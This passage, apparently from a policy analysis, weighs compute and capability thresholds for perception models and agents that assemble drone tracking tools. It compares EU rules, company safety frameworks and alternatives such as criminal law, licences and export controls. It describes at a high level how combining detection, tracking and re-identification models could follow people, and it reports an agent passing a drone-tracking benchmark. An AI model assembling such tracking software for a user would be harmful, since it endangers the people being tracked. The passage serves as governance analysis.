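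Perception models need far less. Meta reported that it trained its original Segment Anything Model, released in 2023, on 256 A100 chips for 68 hours. Each chip can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, which gives an upper limit:

*256 chips × 68 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations*

This is one five-hundredth of the EU figure. The calculation leaves out the earlier training of the model's image encoder, but including it would still leave the total far below that figure. Training DINOv3, a much larger Meta model from 2025 that developers use to build detectors and other perception tools, took 61,440 chip-hours on newer H100s. Even at full speed, these chips could have performed only about 2.2 × 10^23 operations in that time, or about 2 per cent of the EU figure.

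Lowering the compute limit enough to include the Segment Anything Model would also bring in GPT-3, a 2020 language model that nobody now considers especially dangerous. The lower limit would still miss many smaller detectors. Computing power roughly indicates how capable a general language model is, but a detector can become very good at one narrow task with little compute.

The best defence of the EU's figure is that it only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is safe, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. A developer can also calculate compute before training finishes, whereas a capability test needs a working model. However, these rules apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and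 can generate text, speech, images or video. A detector that returns boxes around people would normally fall outside that definition, however well it finds them.

Some open-weight agents fall under the limit too. A language model's training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, its 2025 open-weight model. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU figure. A capability test doesn't have this problem, because evaluators can give small and large models the same task.

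### One ability with lawful and harmful uses

A rescue team and a stalker can use the same model, so its score on a tracking test can't distinguish between their uses. If regulators set a threshold low enough to restrict the stalker, they also restrict the rescue team, and rescue teams are probably far more common than stalkers among people who download such a model for use on a drone.

Biology has the same difficulty, and companies have partly solved it by using thresholds to restrict who can use an ability instead of banning it. Anthropic blocks some dangerous biological requests for most users but exempts users it trusts, so a researcher can still get help. A company that hosts an agent could similarly ask for more information from customers who want software to follow people, while letting a fire service keep using the agent. It would make some mistakes, since a stalker can pose as a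 worried relative.

Harmful and lawful uses don't always need the same capabilities. Someone searching footage for a stolen bag doesn't need to re-identify people, and Nguyen and colleagues nearly eliminated that ability from a search system with little loss of accuracy on other objects. The distinction is much weaker for search and rescue or security work, where the purpose is to find people.

### Abilities that nobody intended

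The same study found that models trained to match objects could also re-identify people. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) is a weaker example. It used general image-and-text models, with no further training, to find the same temple or product in different pictures. It tested only objects and fictional characters, so it doesn't establish how well the method would work on real people, but it suggests that general training can supply much of what a matching task needs.

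A threshold that applied only to models sold for surveillance would miss such abilities, but one based on measured ability need not.

A capability threshold still depends on someone thinking of the test and running it. OpenAI has staff to run such tests, and it treats any single round as a lower limit on what a model can do, since people later find better ways to use the model. A university group that publishes a tracker may have two doctoral students and no budget for safety work. If hosting sites asked developers to report a score on a standard public benchmark, such a group could do so, but the score would not reveal abilities that the benchmark leaves out.

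### Danger in the combination

A detector, a tracker and a re-identification model may each look harmless, but a program that combines them can follow someone across a building. If there are 20 good models of each kind, there are 8,000 ways to combine one of each. Nobody will test them all, and no single developer is responsible for the combined system.

Companies have begun to test more than the model alone. Google tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with its models, and OpenAI's framework covers agents that represent a substantial advance in capability. Neither policy makes anyone responsible for a program that someone else builds from components that others have published.

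It is better to test the agent that assembles the models, because an evaluator can give it a few assembly tasks instead of trying every combination. This test would miss a skilled engineer who needs no agent, but a threshold on models was unlikely to stop that person anyway.

### Release without recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, crossing a capability threshold can no longer trigger any action, so only a test before release can change the decision to publish them.

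OpenAI counts the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even if the model is already deployed. Its testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, and under its framework they should try further training if the company plans to publish the weights. That is the right standard for perception models too, since further training can greatly improve a small downloaded model, as it did in DroneCATS.

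Google allows itself to publish a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The principle is sensible because openness has real benefits, but it lets the developer judge a decision that it can't reverse and may profit from. An outside check would be most useful at this point, but the GovAI reviewer notes that Google's framework provides for outside experts only "as needed".

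### The rising baseline

Thresholds that compare a model with its rivals can also miss gradual increases in risk. If each yearly release adds 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, as in the earlier example, no release will meet a threshold that requires a gain of 10 points over the previous year's models. The second release would meet the threshold if gains were measured from a fixed starting date.

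All three companies leave some room for marginal reasoning:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It promises to do so only if overall risk would not rise meaningfully, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer.
- Google takes into account what other public models can do and how few safeguards they have, since its own release may then add little risk.
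- Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Each company may be right that its own release adds little risk because similar models are already available. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can grow even though each decision looks reasonable. The argument is even easier to make for open perception models, because a similar model nearly always exists.

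Fixed dates are the best reply to this objection. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of one. Publishing absolute as well as marginal risk also helps. Anthropic estimates both the risk its own systems add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Its policy requires its board and an independent trust to approve a risk report when marginal reasoning plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. These rules make the trend visible but don't require anyone to stop it.

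### Thresholds for agents

The objections are much weaker for agents that assemble perception tools unaided. Only a few developers make the best agents, and they usually host them, so they can tighten safeguards when a test result is worrying. The ability can also be measured, and someone other than the developer can run the test, as with Drone-Bench.

Yet no company framework has a threshold for this ability. Astra's cyber results led OpenAI to make a public announcement under its Preparedness Framework. About a month later, Astra was reported to have passed every part of Drone-Bench, but the framework has no category for that result. OpenAI does study "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, but only where it would lead to one of the harms OpenAI defines as severe. Anthropic's policy lists robotics and weapons development among the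 fields in which automated research could be dangerous, but its evaluations currently cover only AI research.

A threshold modelled on Google's lower tier would fit better than one designed for catastrophes. For example, it could apply to any agent that, given a plain request and public tools, produces software that finds and follows a consenting participant through an unfamiliar building in at least half of its runs. The developer could still release the agent, but would have to monitor for misuse, ask more of customers who want this kind of software, and run a trial with novices before publishing the weights. The one-half figure is arbitrary, and a pilot study might provide a better one.

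Companies that inspect bridges or search for missing people would face extra questions under such a threshold, and some would turn to less careful suppliers. The threshold would also give governments only months of extra time if open agents are as close behind in drone software as they were in AISI's cyber tests. Governments could at least see when that time was running out if researchers followed Fishman's advice to include open models in general risk evaluations.

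Developers of open agents would have to adopt the threshold too, and several leading developers are in China. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, and that it would prefer third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments. Without an arrangement like that, a threshold would mostly restrain companies that were already willing to test.

### Alternatives to thresholds

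Other measures act on the user, the publication, the drone or the place under attack. There is no strong evidence that any of them prevents harm from perception models in particular, so the table gives the closest available evidence.

| Measure | Nearest evidence | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Regulators have stopped companies such as Rite Aid | Data-protection and consumer authorities |
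| Risk review before release | Established in biology, little used in robotics | Funders, journals, conferences and employers |
| Licence terms | Common, with no measured effect on attackers | The developer, through the courts |
| Monitoring by hosts | Companies have found and banned some misusers | Hosting companies |
| Export controls | Led Anthropic to withdraw hosted models | Governments |
| Criminal law | Police have stopped several drone plots | Police and courts |
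| Drone registration | Little evidence on deliberate attackers | Aviation authorities and police |
| Site protection | American forces stopped many Islamic State drones | Armed forces, police and site operators |

#### Rules on use

The EU AI Act regulates some uses of biometrics regardless of the model's size. Since February 2025, it has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. It also bans police from using biometrics to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions that include searching for missing people, preventing an imminent attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

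This approach avoids several of the problems with thresholds. The law can treat a rescue team and a stalker differently even when they use the same detector, and the rule doesn't go out of date when a better model appears. It is most likely to work against organisations that have an address, a budget and a reputation.

The Act works less well against the least and most capable attackers. It doesn't impose a user's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so an abusive ex-partner would face stalking and privacy laws instead. It also doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, which excludes some of the most capable state users. Because the Act defines biometric identification systems by their purpose, a general object-search tool might escape attention until somebody used it to identify people.

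#### Criminal law

Fishman also prefers to restrict how people use models rather than how developers train them, partly because he doesn't want democracies to fall behind technologically. He proposes that the US Congress state explicitly that deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence counts as premeditation, that doing so for a designated foreign terrorist organisation counts as material support, and that using a model to target people for characteristics such as race or religion could bring federal hate-crime charges. He would not increase liability for developers of the underlying models.

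These changes would give prosecutors clearer charges, and the second might allow them to act before an attack. But the first two depend on fine-tuning, and an attacker may not need to fine-tune a model. A detector can already find people, and an agent can connect it to other tools without changing the weights. A law about planning violence with the help of any software would cover more cases than one about altering a model.

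Criminal law has the most direct record of stopping attacks among the measures in the table, because police stopped the plots in Phoenix, Tennessee, Belgium and Queensland before anyone was hurt. Those arrests depended on investigation, not on AI-specific offences. Nobody knows how many potential attackers the threat of prison deters, and that threat can't deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

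#### Review before release

Robotics researchers publish a lot of code, and according to Righetti and Boulanin they have little guidance on which of it might be dangerous. Preprint servers in biology and medicine screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks, but robotics has no equivalent. Righetti and Boulanin want researchers to ask, before publishing, what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The likelihood depends on how finished the work is and how easily others can get it. A theoretical paper is harder to misuse than a tested software package with instructions. Drone flight software poses more risk than an open design for a surgical robot, because it can be misused more directly and a drone can travel.

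They illustrate the next step with a common grid that rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. Reviewers can use the score to help decide whether to accept the risk, reduce it, leave the work unpublished, or alert others who can act. A reviewer might give a package that tracks people 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, a score of 6. The explanation under the grid puts 6 in both the medium and high bands, so two reviewers who agreed on every judgement could still reach different decisions.

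The advice on release is more useful than the scores. Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can leave out problematic details, release parts in stages while they watch for misuse, publish a version with fewer functions, or give the full version only to people who identify themselves and explain what they want it for. Gene synthesis companies already ask customers such questions. A developer of tracking software could, for instance, publish its paper and test results but require people to apply for access to the finished program.

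Funders could make a risk assessment a condition of a grant, and journals could reward good assessments, so enforcement wouldn't have to wait for a new law. Righetti and Boulanin worry that companies or governments might use such screening as an excuse to close off research, and want clear rules that the research community sets for itself. They also propose a record of real cases of misuse. That would help fill the gap left by conflict datasets, which contain almost no cases of stalking.

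A review has little value once an equivalent package is public. It also depends on researchers being willing to find problems in their own work. Righetti and Boulanin draw lessons from other fields but do not measure how much misuse a review prevents.

#### Licences and hosts

A licence can forbid using a model for surveillance or violence while leaving it free for everyone else. Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, prohibits customers from weaponising them, and it signed an open letter with five other robotics organisations against weaponised general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin point out that such terms can apply across borders and that they give a developer grounds to refuse updates, withdraw access or sue.

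They also accept that self-imposed red lines may be too weak a legal basis for holding violators to account. The remedies work much better for a robot that needs spare parts and updates than for a file that works offline. A licence may influence a company with lawyers, but it is unlikely to stop a person who is prepared to break a court order, and the developer would probably never learn who had broken the licence.

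Hosts can do more by monitoring the customers they run models for and removing programs packaged for stalking. Fishman recommends that companies hosting open models build teams of analysts like those at the leading laboratories, work that his own company supports. He concedes that terrorists could still run models on their own machines. These measures would make misuse harder and slow experimentation, though some users would go elsewhere, as people refused by Claude have done. Removing ready-made tools might hinder an ex-partner with no technical skill more than an armed group with an engineer.

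#### Export controls

Export controls work when a government can identify what it wants to control and a supplier has to hand it over. Anthropic could obey the US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it ran both models on servers it controlled. A directive would not restrict access to a detector that thousands of people have already copied, and US export rules generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to download. Governments can also control some drones and thermal cameras because they pass through suppliers and customs.

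This could matter for armed groups, since Lyammouri and Milnes found that a shortage of drones limited groups in the Sahel more than a lack of ability. It would do little to stop a lone attacker who buys a consumer drone in a local shop. Controls on perception models themselves would mainly burden researchers abroad, who use the same models to count wildlife or guide farm machines.

#### Drones and places

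Many countries require owners to register drones above a certain weight, and some require drones to broadcast an identity in flight. These rules help police trace careless pilots and distinguish ordinary flights from suspicious ones. People planning an attack have a reason not to comply, so registration probably helps police investigate attacks more than it helps prevent them. It does not affect an attacker who searches footage without flying a drone.

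Defenders can protect likely targets without knowing which model an attacker used, if any. Fishman urges such targets to adopt some defences that armies have developed in recent wars. Governments and site operators would have to decide who may use these defences, since measures against drones can endanger lawful aircraft and interfere with communications. Airports, parliaments and large public events can justify the expense. Someone who has left a violent partner can't protect every street they use, and is more likely to benefit from a confidential address, limits on who may search camera footage, and police who respond when the partner breaks a court order.
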